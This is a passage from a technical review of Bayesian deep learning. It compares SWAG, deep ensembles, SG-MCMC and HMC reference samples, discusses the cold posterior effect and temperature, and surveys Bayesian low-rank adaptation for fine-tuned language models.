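Seligmann and colleagues later compared SWAG with the released HMC samples, also using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A single SWAG Gaussian, dropout and the variational optimizer IVON each had a lower total variation distance from HMC than a deep ensemble did. Ensembles of these approximations were closer still. MultiIVON was the closest at every level of corruption, with MultiSWAG just behind. Last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer than the MAP solution.

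These results seem to conflict with the previous section, where large plain ensembles had lower log loss than ensembles of SWAG Gaussians. Deep ensembles are more confident than HMC, so SWAG's spread probably moves their predictions toward HMC's by lowering confidence, even where this raises the log loss.

A 2021 NeurIPS competition also scored entries by agreement and total variation. Shen and colleagues list the three best results.

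| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiIVON, early version | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 |
| MultiSWAG combined with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 |

MedMNIST is a collection of small medical images. All three entries combined several networks or several Gaussians. The second entry also used SGLD, so its result can't be attributed to SWAG alone, and competitors tuned their methods for these tasks.

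Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, found a weakness in SWAG that these scores may not reveal. They fitted networks of 2,651 to 20,501 weights to artificial data and used samples from three HMC chains as the reference. They compared samples using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if the distributions are the same. In one problem, SWAG was among the closest methods to HMC in predictions, but its 95% intervals contained the true value at most 20% of the time across ten learning rates. Deep ensembles reached 95% coverage at their best setting and were the closest to HMC overall, in both weights and predictions.

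A distance between predictions can be small even when the predictions have the right center but too little spread, as may have happened with SWAG here. Staber and Da Veiga also tried the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which uses the gradient of the log posterior instead of reference samples. SWAG had one of the lowest values despite its narrow intervals, so this score can't replace checking the intervals.

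### R-hat and the need for several basins

If HMC chains from different starting points settle into separate regions, no single chain represents the posterior. The standard test for this is R-hat, which compares the variance of a quantity within each chain to its variance when the chains are pooled. For M chains of N samples each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain means. Izmailov and colleagues use

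σ² = W(N − 1)/N + V

R-hat = σ²(M + 1)/(MW) − (N − 1)/(MN).

R-hat is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution and larger if they are stuck in different regions. Suppose three chains of 240 samples each estimate the probability that an image shows a cat, with a variance of 0.01 within each chain. If the chain means are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, R-hat is 1.01. If the means are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it is 2.33.

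Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every predicted class probability on the test sets. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most R-hat values for the weights were also small, but some were very large, so the chains sampled different weight distributions. Some of this difference may be harmless, since chains can settle on different orderings of the same hidden units.

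They conclude that a single long chain captures the variety of predictions almost as well as several chains, since two or three chains were only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation. Because an HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, they infer that the posterior contains connected regions in which networks make very different predictions. The posterior density had three apparently separate peaks on a plane through three samples from one chain, although the chain had moved between them.

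This changes the argument for visiting several basins. SWAG and short SG-MCMC runs gain from new starting points partly because they stay near one solution. A sampler that travels much further along the connected regions could find much of the same variety from one start. However, separate training runs still find this variety with far less compute than HMC.

A threshold of 1.1 is also fairly loose. With three chains of 240 samples, R-hat stays below 1.1 as long as the standard deviation of the chain means is less than 0.28 times the standard deviation within a chain. If a class probability varies between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each chain, the chain means can have a standard deviation of about 0.11 and still pass, which is enough to change the predicted class of an ambiguous image.

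### Why HMC fails on corrupted images

HMC lost its advantage on corrupted test images. An HMC chain was slightly less accurate on them than a single SGD network, 6 points less accurate than the deep ensemble and 8 points less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results from approximate methods on such images may indicate that the methods match the posterior poorly.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that HMC was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on clean images, but classified only 44% of the most heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for MAP. They traced this failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

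The simplest example of the problem is MNIST, where the corner pixels are zero in every training image. A weight attached to one of these pixels can't affect the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks the weight to zero. If noise lightens the corners of a test image, this MAP solution is unaffected by the change, while each posterior sample multiplies the new pixel values by weights drawn from the prior.

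Suppose 100 such pixels each rise to 0.3, and the prior variance is 0.2. The input to every hidden unit then gains a random term with variance 100 × 0.3² × 0.2 = 1.8, or a standard deviation of 1.3. These terms would cancel in the average if the model were linear in its weights, because the weights have mean zero, but the nonlinear units of a neural network prevent this.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove a more general version. If some weighted sum of the input features has the same value in every training example, the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the same holds for the image patches that each filter covers. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, and the Bayesian average got much worse but the MAP solution did not. Noise along the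 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because they average MAP solutions, in which the weights that the data don't determine are near zero. SWAG avoids it for a similar reason, since it fits its Gaussian to weights collected during an optimization run. Both methods are robust here because they leave out part of the posterior's spread.

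This explanation doesn't account for SGLD, the most accurate method on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁶ and 512 minibatches per epoch, so a weight that the data don't determine spreads to about the width of the prior within a few hundred epochs. Their chains ran for 10,000 epochs, so SGLD should also have drawn these weights from the prior. Something else must distinguish it from HMC, perhaps the extra movement that gradient noise causes in the sharper directions.

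The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer, with a covariance proportional to that of the training inputs plus a small constant, which gives little variance to the undetermined directions. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on a fully connected network for MNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. It improved most on noisy images but remained worse than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The networks were small, and each result came from one chain of 100 iterations.

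### Doubts about the reference itself

HMC guarantees correct samples only in the limit of an infinitely long run. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reexamined the three released chains for CIFAR-10 and found that all three predicted the same class for 90% of the clean test images, but for less than 60% of the images under some kinds of corruption.

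To see how much of the disagreement between the three chains came from the limited number of samples, Sharma and colleagues resampled the first chain with replacement to create simulated chains. These agreed on more than 94% of the images for every dataset. From this they conclude that the real chains do not each explore the full range of predictions, and that more chains would probably find regions that none of the three visited.

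The resampling treats successive HMC samples as independent, so it understates the expected variation if they are correlated. But strong correlation would mean that each chain explores slowly. The result is also compatible with the R-hat values, which were computed on clean images and allow sizable differences between chains.

Small differences between methods in the table therefore mean little. The gap between SGD and the others is large enough to trust. On clean images, SGLD, SGHMC and the deep ensemble have total variations between 0.109 and 0.115. The HMC chains differ from each other by 0.074, so a better reference could change the order of these three methods. If the reference misses some regions of the posterior, the comparison also penalizes methods that reach them.

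Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out an unexplored region that contains most of the probability. Sommer and Rügamer point out that the 2021 study could run only a few long chains.

Sharma and colleagues go further and question the goal of matching the posterior over all the weights. In their experiments, networks with random values for only some weights usually predicted as well as networks with random values for all of them, or better. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, SWAG applied only to the input layer and first residual block beat SWAG applied to every weight and used one eleventh of the memory.

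### Reference comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses HMC as the standard for comparing the uncertainty estimates of variational inference and ensembles in a classification example. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) tests samplers on a Bayesian neural network by comparing predicted probabilities, rather than weights, with a numerical reference. It measures the error in the average probability for each class.

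*Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) compares HMC, a variational fit and a hybrid that uses the variational fit to reduce the number of weights HMC samples. All three use the same prior and likelihood, so they have the same target posterior, and each HMC method runs ten chains. The settings include a step size for full HMC in only two of the four problems, but for the hybrid in all four.

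In the hybrid, the variational approximation can affect the reference used to judge it, because the trajectory length depends on the spread of the weights in the variational fit. Izmailov and colleagues used the spread of the prior instead. Variational Gaussians with independent weights tend to be too narrow, as in the earlier two-weight example. Trajectories based on such a fit would be too short, so the chains would need more iterations to cover the posterior.

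## Temperature: how widely the samples are spread

Every sampler in the comparison with HMC targeted the Bayes posterior. Many practical runs target a narrower distribution, sometimes by accident. A tempered posterior has a density proportional to

exp(−U(θ)/T),

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior. Researchers call a posterior with T below 1 cold and one with T above 1 warm. As T approaches zero, the samples gather at the MAP solution.

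### Temperature and disagreement

In a basin where U = ½ θᵀHθ, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with covariance TH⁻¹. Its standard deviation in every direction is proportional to √T, so samples at T = 0.01 lie on average a tenth as far from the center as samples at T = 1.

As the temperature T falls, the predictive diversity of the samples shrinks faster than the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose that in a two-class problem at T = 1, the sampled networks give one class an average probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictive diversity is then about 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats. At T = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01 and the diversity to about 0.0002 nats.

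Dividing U by T has the same effect as observing the whole dataset 1/T times and shrinking the variance of a Gaussian prior from α² to Tα². Some researchers temper only the likelihood. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that lowering the temperature improves predictions whether or not the prior is also tempered.

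To sample at temperature T, a Langevin sampler adds noise with variance 2αT instead of 2α. Minibatch gradients add noise of their own, so the samples can be spread much more widely than they should be at that temperature. In the earlier one-weight example, with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a gradient variance of 20, the stationary variance becomes (2T + 2)/1.9. At T = 0.01 this is 1.06, while the correct value is 0.01.

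### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights for two networks at temperatures from 1 down to about 10⁻⁴, using a cyclical sampler with momentum and a separate step size for each layer. One was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs, which produced 27 networks to average. The other was a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews.

At T = 1 the averaged ResNet-20 samples classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one network trained with SGD. Accuracy and log loss both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 10⁻⁴ the averaged samples outperformed the SGD network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

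They then looked for a fault in the sampler. In an accurate simulation, the momentum in each group of weights follows a known distribution, and 98.9% of the measured values fell inside its 99% interval. This is a fairly weak test, since a chain confined to one basin could also pass it. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and T = 1 predicted best. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not move the best temperature to 1. Collecting more samples would not have helped enough either, since by extrapolation an infinite ensemble at T = 1 would lower the log loss only from 0.358 to 0.341.

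The prior was therefore a suspected cause. Networks drawn from a Gaussian prior with variance 1 assigned nearly all training images to the same few classes, so this prior describes image classifiers poorly. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors, often without discussing them. Li and colleagues ran their preconditioned SGLD experiments at T = 1/√n, about 0.004 for 60,000 images, because of a programming mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran their cyclical SG-MCMC experiments at 0.0045, also unintentionally at first, and later added a study of temperature. At 0.0045, the samples in a quadratic basin spread only 7% as widely as the posterior. The small gain from sampling over Snapshot ensembles is therefore evidence about a very cold posterior, and only weak evidence about the Bayes posterior.

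### Sampling without data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss. Colder posteriors were slightly better only on calibration error. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code and default settings, they also got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1 on this task, where the original paper had reported about 81%.

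On CIFAR-10 they did reproduce the effect, and they traced it to data augmentation. The table gives their results for a ResNet-20 with the original sampler and two types of normalization layer.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
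| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior improved results with data augmentation and worsened them without it, whichever normalization the network used. The best result in the table used both augmentation and a cold posterior, so a user who wants the accuracy that augmentation brings also has to account for temperature.

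Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalization. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, with nearly identical log loss, and they called the result slightly inconclusive. The two groups' accuracies at T = 1 for this setup (84.3% and 87.1%) differ by almost three points, more than the effect in dispute.

Cooling can help on unfamiliar inputs even without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on images with strong added noise. SGD was about 60% accurate, while single HMC samples at T = 1 were about 20% accurate. HMC at T = 0.001 performed about as well as SGD. This fits the earlier explanation for HMC's failure on corrupted images. A weight that the data don't determine has variance Tα², so cooling shrinks the weight toward zero, as weight decay does.

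### How much an augmented image should count

Augmentation changes the distribution that a minibatch sampler targets. Kapoor and colleagues consider K possible versions of each image, of which the sampler sees a random one at each visit. On average, each version contributes 1/K of its log likelihood to the gradient. The sampler therefore targets

p(θ) Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K),

where tⱼ(xᵢ) is version j of image i. This is a posterior for the enlarged dataset with its likelihood at temperature K. Sampling at T = 1/K would cancel the exponent and count every version as a full observation. In the experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, a flip and a shift of up to four pixels each way allow 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions, so this temperature would be about 0.006.

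That is too cold if the versions resemble each other. In the extreme case where augmentation returns the same image every time, the extra versions carry no information and T = 1 is correct. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, solve a simple case exactly, the estimation of a mean from Gaussian data. Each observation has variance σ², and each of its B copies adds independent noise with variance s². If the model treats all the copies as independent observations, the likelihood temperature that restores the correct posterior is

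T* = (s² + Bσ²)/(s² + σ²).

With ten copies and s² = σ², T* is 5.5, so the ten copies count as about 1.8 independent ones. This is consistent with the cold posterior effect even though T* is above 1, because a minibatch sampler gives each copy a tenth of its full weight, which already corresponds to a temperature of 10. Moving from 10 to 5.5 means cooling the sampler to T = 0.55.

The example explains why some cooling is right, but not why temperatures of 0.01 or less work so well. With many copies, a temperature of 0.01 would be right only if the added noise had about 99 times the variance of the data. Bachmann and colleagues also tested networks whose architecture makes them nearly insensitive to the augmentations. These networks needed less cooling, as the theory predicts, because they learn little from additional copies.

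### How confident the likelihood is about its labels

Kapoor and colleagues find another cause in the usual classification likelihood. Suppose that, before seeing the label of a training image, every list of probabilities over C classes is equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of the correct class is 2/(C + 1). With 100 classes this is only 2%, even though people labeled the image carefully and the label is almost certainly right. Tempering the likelihood counts the label 1/T times and gives

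(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T),

which is 50.5% at T = 0.01. A real network's prior does not make all probabilities equally plausible, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Laurence Aitchison had earlier also attributed the effect to the labels. If a dataset keeps only images on which H annotators agreed, each label represents H matching judgments, so the likelihood should be raised to the power H, which corresponds to T = 1/H.

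Kapoor and colleagues propose a model that explicitly represents confidence in the labels. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with a parameter that favors confident predictions on the training images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary likelihood performed best at T = 0.001, while the new model was near its best at T = 1 and its performance changed little with temperature. The user still has to choose the Dirichlet parameter, which controls confidence in place of the temperature.

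Researchers disagree about whether this makes cold posteriors legitimate. Raising class probabilities to the power 1/T leaves them summing to less than 1. For example, (0.5, 0.5) at T = 0.5 becomes (0.25, 0.25), and the missing 0.5 has to be assigned to an outcome that can never occur. Wenzel and colleagues reject this as non-Bayesian. Kapoor and colleagues see nothing wrong with it, and prefer to interpret the exponent as 1/T observations of the same label. For Gaussian process regression, which allows exact inference, *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) shows that every tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior under some other prior, so tuning the temperature there amounts to tuning the prior.

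### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sommer and Rügamer treat the cause of the cold posterior effect as largely settled, attributing much of the effect to data augmentation and the classification likelihood rather than to a flawed posterior. Their explanation fits the CIFAR-10 experiments well, but newer results show that cold posteriors also help in other settings.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* reports tests at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without augmentation. Variational fits with independent weights improved markedly when cooled. Results for the Laplace approximation were mixed, and ensembles trained to keep their members' weights apart hardly changed. Replacing the Gaussian prior with any of three heavier-tailed priors made little difference. Cooling may therefore help by compensating for approximation errors,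 which exact samples would not have. The comparison between methods is rough because the tuning favored accuracy and had a limited budget.

In *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles*, Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues (2026) used Langevin sampling on a ResNet-20 with about 300,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. On the 1,000 test images least like the training data, a temperature between 0 and 1 again gave the best result, with lower log loss than both the MAP solution and the Bayes posterior. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, because they measured only these outliers and don't state in the main text whether they used augmentation. Their theory, solved for a much simpler model, predicts that the best temperature rises as test data become less similar to the training data. The opposite happened with the noisy MNIST images, probably because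 noise activates weights that ordinary test photographs leave unused.

In reinforcement learning, *Priors Matter* (2025) finds a clear link between lower temperatures and better performance on a set of small video games. The networks predict future rewards, which are numbers rather than class labels, so the cause can't be an underconfident classification likelihood, but it could be a mistaken assumption about the noise in those rewards.

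*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that the effect lacked a complete explanation, and newer evidence does not point to a single cause. Wilson and Izmailov consider the effect unsurprising, since any mismatch between model and data can make a temperature other than 1 give the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues instead see a best temperature below 1 as a sign of a fault in the model that researchers should find and repair.

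### Learning rate and scale as temperatures

Some methods set a temperature implicitly. In variational training, for example, users often multiply the KL term by a number λ below 1. Wenzel and colleagues prove that this fits the Gaussian to a posterior whose likelihood has temperature λ, and they list published values of λ from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵.

For SGD at a constant rate, the learning rate plays this role. If the assumptions of Mandt and colleagues held and the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction, the weights at learning rate ε would have ε/ε* times the posterior covariance, where ε* is the matching rate. This is exactly the posterior at temperature

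T = ε/ε*.

For the image classifiers of Maddox and colleagues, the matching rate is about 4 and a practical rate is 0.1. This gives T = 0.025, so the weights would spread about 16% as widely as the posterior.

This is only an illustration, because the assumptions fail in deep networks. A single run can have a temperature above 1 in one direction and below 1 in another. In the earlier two-direction example with noise proportional to curvature, SGD at the matching rate had a temperature of 2 in the sharp direction and 0.02 in the flat one.

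This uneven spread carries over to SWAG, where halving the scale factor halves the temperature of the fitted Gaussian. Scale factors of 0.25 and 0.5 did about equally well in the 2019 test, although their temperatures differ by a factor of two. Tuning the learning rate or the scale on validation data selects a spread that predicts well, whether or not it matches the posterior's width. The best spread can also change with the number of networks in the average, as it did in the ensembles of Jordahn and colleagues.

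## Sampling the fine-tuned weights of language models

A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 4 bytes per weight. A SWAG Gaussian over all the weights with K = 20 would need 22 times as much storage, or about 600 gigabytes, and each sample from an SG-MCMC chain would take up 28 gigabytes. Researchers therefore freeze most of the pretrained weights and sample only those that change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

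### Low-rank adaptation

The most common way to fine-tune few weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and train a change to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, A is an r × n matrix and B is an m × r matrix. The pair (A, B) is usually called an adapter, and r is its rank. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, for example, the query matrix of an attention layer has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many as the full matrix.

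Fine-tuning starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, the user can add BA to W₀, so a single fine-tuned model takes no more computation to run than the pretrained model.

Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers takes 4.2 million weights. A full covariance matrix over these weights would have about 8.8 × 10¹² distinct entries, so even a Gaussian over the adapter weights needs an approximate covariance.

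### The prior and the posterior over an adapter

Write Δ for all the adapter weights. The Bayesian prediction becomes

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ,

where D is the fine-tuning data only. A Gaussian prior centered on zero for A and B is centered on the pretrained model, because BA = 0 gives back W₀. Weight decay on the adapter therefore pulls the model toward its pretrained state. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) sets its regularization so that the pretrained model, Mistral-7b, acts as the prior in this way.

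The posterior describes which changes to the pretrained model the fine-tuning data support. It does not include uncertainty about the frozen weights, so all samples share any error in the pretrained model that the adapter cannot correct.

The posterior from one dataset can also serve as the prior for the next. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another. After each book, they used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the adapter weights as the prior for the next book. The loss on earlier books stayed low, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model forgot them.

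Inserting any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between A and B leaves their product unchanged. At rank 8, the likelihood is therefore flat along 64 directions per adapted matrix. These directions form a curved valley like the one in the two-weight network w₁w₂x, and a Gaussian over both factors cannot match its shape.

### SWAG on LoRA weights

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to adapters on LLaMA-2-7B. The adapters had rank 8 and covered the query and value matrices and the output layer, about 4.5 million weights in total. They held the learning rate constant at half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning, took snapshots of the adapter, and fitted the SWAG Gaussian to them. With K = 20, the Gaussian takes up about 400 megabytes. To predict, they drew 15 adapters from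 the Gaussian and averaged their predicted probabilities. Their MultiSWAG version repeats the fine-tuning five times and fits a Gaussian to each run.

The tests used multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, with results averaged over three runs. The table covers two of the four datasets. Dropout here means randomly switching off parts of the adapter at prediction time. Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Laplace approximation around one trained adapter.

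| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE (%) | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 | 0.68 | 9.1 | 78.3 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Dropout | 77.7 | 0.68 | 8.7 | 77.8 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| Ensemble of 5 adapters | 78.0 | 0.68 | 9.0 | 77.5 | 0.67 | 6.6 |
| SWA | 81.2 | 1.00 | 14.9 | 82.7 | 1.06 | 14.2 |
| SWAG | 81.9 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 6.5 |
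| MultiSWAG | 82.8 | 0.49 | 4.7 | 83.7 | 0.53 | 6.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.9 | 0.65 | 6.4 | 85.1 | 0.49 | 5.4 |

SWA raised accuracy by three to four points but made the log loss about 50% worse, because the averaged adapter was much too confident. Sampling around that average lowered the log loss from 1.00 to 0.60 on OpenBookQA. With image classifiers, by contrast, SWA itself had lowered the log loss and supplied much of SWAG's gain. Temperature scaling can also reduce overconfidence by fitting a single parameter, but Onal and colleagues did not test it.

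MultiSWAG and Laplace-LoRA have similar log losses, but MultiSWAG needs five fine-tuning runs instead of one. With one run each, SWAG had a lower log loss on OpenBookQA, while Laplace-LoRA had a lower one on ARC-Easy and on the harder ARC-Challenge (0.88 against 1.12 for SWAG). The comparison is rough because Onal and colleagues copied the Laplace-LoRA results from its own paper instead of fitting Laplace-LoRA to their adapters.

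### Newer ways to spread an adapter

Most later methods make fewer weights random. *BLoB* (2024) uses variational training to learn a mean and a variance for each weight in A, and trains B at the same time as an ordinary, non-random matrix. BA is linear in A when B is fixed, so a Gaussian over A gives a Gaussian over the full weight matrix, and there is no curved valley to follow. The table compares the methods for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8.

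| Method | Random weights | What sets their spread |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | A and B (65,536) | Spread of the snapshots |
| BLoB | A (32,768) | One learned variance per weight |
| Training-free Bayesianization | A (32,768) | One noise level for the whole model |
| ScalaBL | 8 numbers between B and A | 8 learned variances |

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. The width of the resulting distribution depends on how sensitive performance is to noise, so it may not match the posterior's width. Another variant, *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), learns a distribution over which of the adapter's r components are active.

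Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared the methods in the table other than SWAG with Laplace-LoRA, dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and averaged ten samples. They found BLoB, training-free Bayesianization and ScalaBL, whose development Samplawski also led, the most promising. These methods often beat the ensembles and took less time to train. Laplace-LoRA, the closest rival of SWAG-LoRA in 2024, was inconsistent, and its memory use grew steeply with the size of the model. The benchmark did not include SWAG-LoRA.

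The results of Samplawski and colleagues also make the earlier tests weaker evidence for the Bayesian methods. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling of one ordinary adapter was about as good as BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every model size. Fine-tuning improves current models little on such datasets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When they enlarged the training set of another task, Winogrande, the Bayesian methods' advantage shrank until all methods performed about equally. The Bayesian methods helped most when the pretrained model had little knowledge of the task and there were few training examples.

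*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Its variational method lowered calibration error by up to 84% and log loss by up to 76% relative to ordinary LoRA, and took about 1.2 times the resources to train. Those are best cases against uncorrected LoRA, which the Qwen3 results show is easy to beat.

### SGHMC on part of Llama 3

Duffield and colleagues used SGHMC, without LoRA, to sample some of the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They froze everything except what they call the last attention layer, which has 218 million weights. That number matches the model's entire final block, whose attention matrices have only about 42 million. Sommer and Rügamer cite the experiment as a success in sampling low-rank adapters, but the chains sampled ordinary weight matrices.

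They ran ten chains in parallel from the same pretrained weights for 20 epochs on a collection of science textbooks and kept only the last network from each. For testing, they took 100 true scientific statements in English, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to complete them. They then repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks.

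The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one, so chance level is 0.5. The table gives the AUROC for two measures of uncertainty, the entropy of the (averaged) prediction and the predictive diversity of the samples.

| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, diversity | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|---|
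| Pretrained Llama 3 | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| SGD, one network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| SGHMC, one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| SGHMC, ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Averaging ten networks raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, and switching from entropy to diversity raised it to 0.95. The experiment didn't include an ensemble of ten SGD networks, so it can't show whether the sampler's noise improved on ten ordinary fine-tuning runs. The test is also easy, since the model's loss on the Samoan statements was more than twice its loss on the English ones.

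Averaging ten sampled networks gave a loss of 4.40 on English text, compared with 4.20 for SGD, which makes the probability of the correct word about 18% lower on (geometric) average. The SGD loss varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the difference may be partly chance. But averaging networks normally lowers the loss, so the individual samples were probably worse than the SGD solution.

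The single chain's diversity score of 0.17 is far below chance, which means that its samples disagreed more on English than on Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical networks. That would explain why the samples disagreed so little, but not why they disagreed more on English.

### Disagreement around one pretrained model

Sampled models that share nearly all their weights might agree too closely to be useful as an ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues saw signs of this in DistilBERT, where ensembles were no more accurate than single models on text tasks. Short training does not explain the result, since one of these tasks took 84,000 updates, close to the 97,000 for an image task on which ensembles did help.

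Methods that use the same B in every sample restrict the samples further, because each sample can change the layer's 4,096-dimensional output only along the eight columns of B. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) regard this restriction as an advantage, because the noise cannot disturb pretrained features that fine-tuning left alone. Separately trained adapters start from different random values of A and learn their own B, so they can change the output in different directions.

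In the results of Onal and colleagues, the gap between the members' average log loss and the ensemble's log loss roughly measures how much separate runs disagree. The gap was about 0.01 on ARC-Easy and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge for five ordinary adapters, and 0.32 and 0.68 for five SWA adapters. All the adapters started from the same pretrained weights, so a shared starting point does not by itself prevent disagreement. The SWA adapters were also much more confident, which widens the gap when models disagree.

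Onal and colleagues attribute part of MultiSWAG's accuracy to exploring several basins, but they did not test whether the runs ended in different basins. Their finding that plain ensembles hardly help conflicts with *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), in which ensembles of adapters with strong weight decay improved accuracy and calibration on models of up to 13 billion weights.

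In the same study by Onal and colleagues, ensembles detected unfamiliar questions better than a single adapter, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.78 on ARC-Easy. The average entropy of the members, which ignores their disagreement, gave the same score. The members' own uncertainty was therefore enough in this experiment, whereas in the Llama 3 experiment disagreement scored higher than entropy.

Samplawski and colleagues tested the disagreement among samples by using it to choose training data. They began with ten labeled examples of a task that asks which formula matches a plotted curve. In each round they retrained the adapter and added the ten unlabeled examples on which the samples' predictions were most diverse. Methods with a single adapter chose examples by entropy instead. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the single adapters. Some of that advantage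 could come from averaging predictions at test time, since the experiment did not separate this effect from the choice of examples.

A model can be well calibrated without averaging over networks that disagree. In most experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single network with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separate networks. Freezing most of the weights limits overconfidence even without an ensemble.

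### Storing, running and distilling the samples

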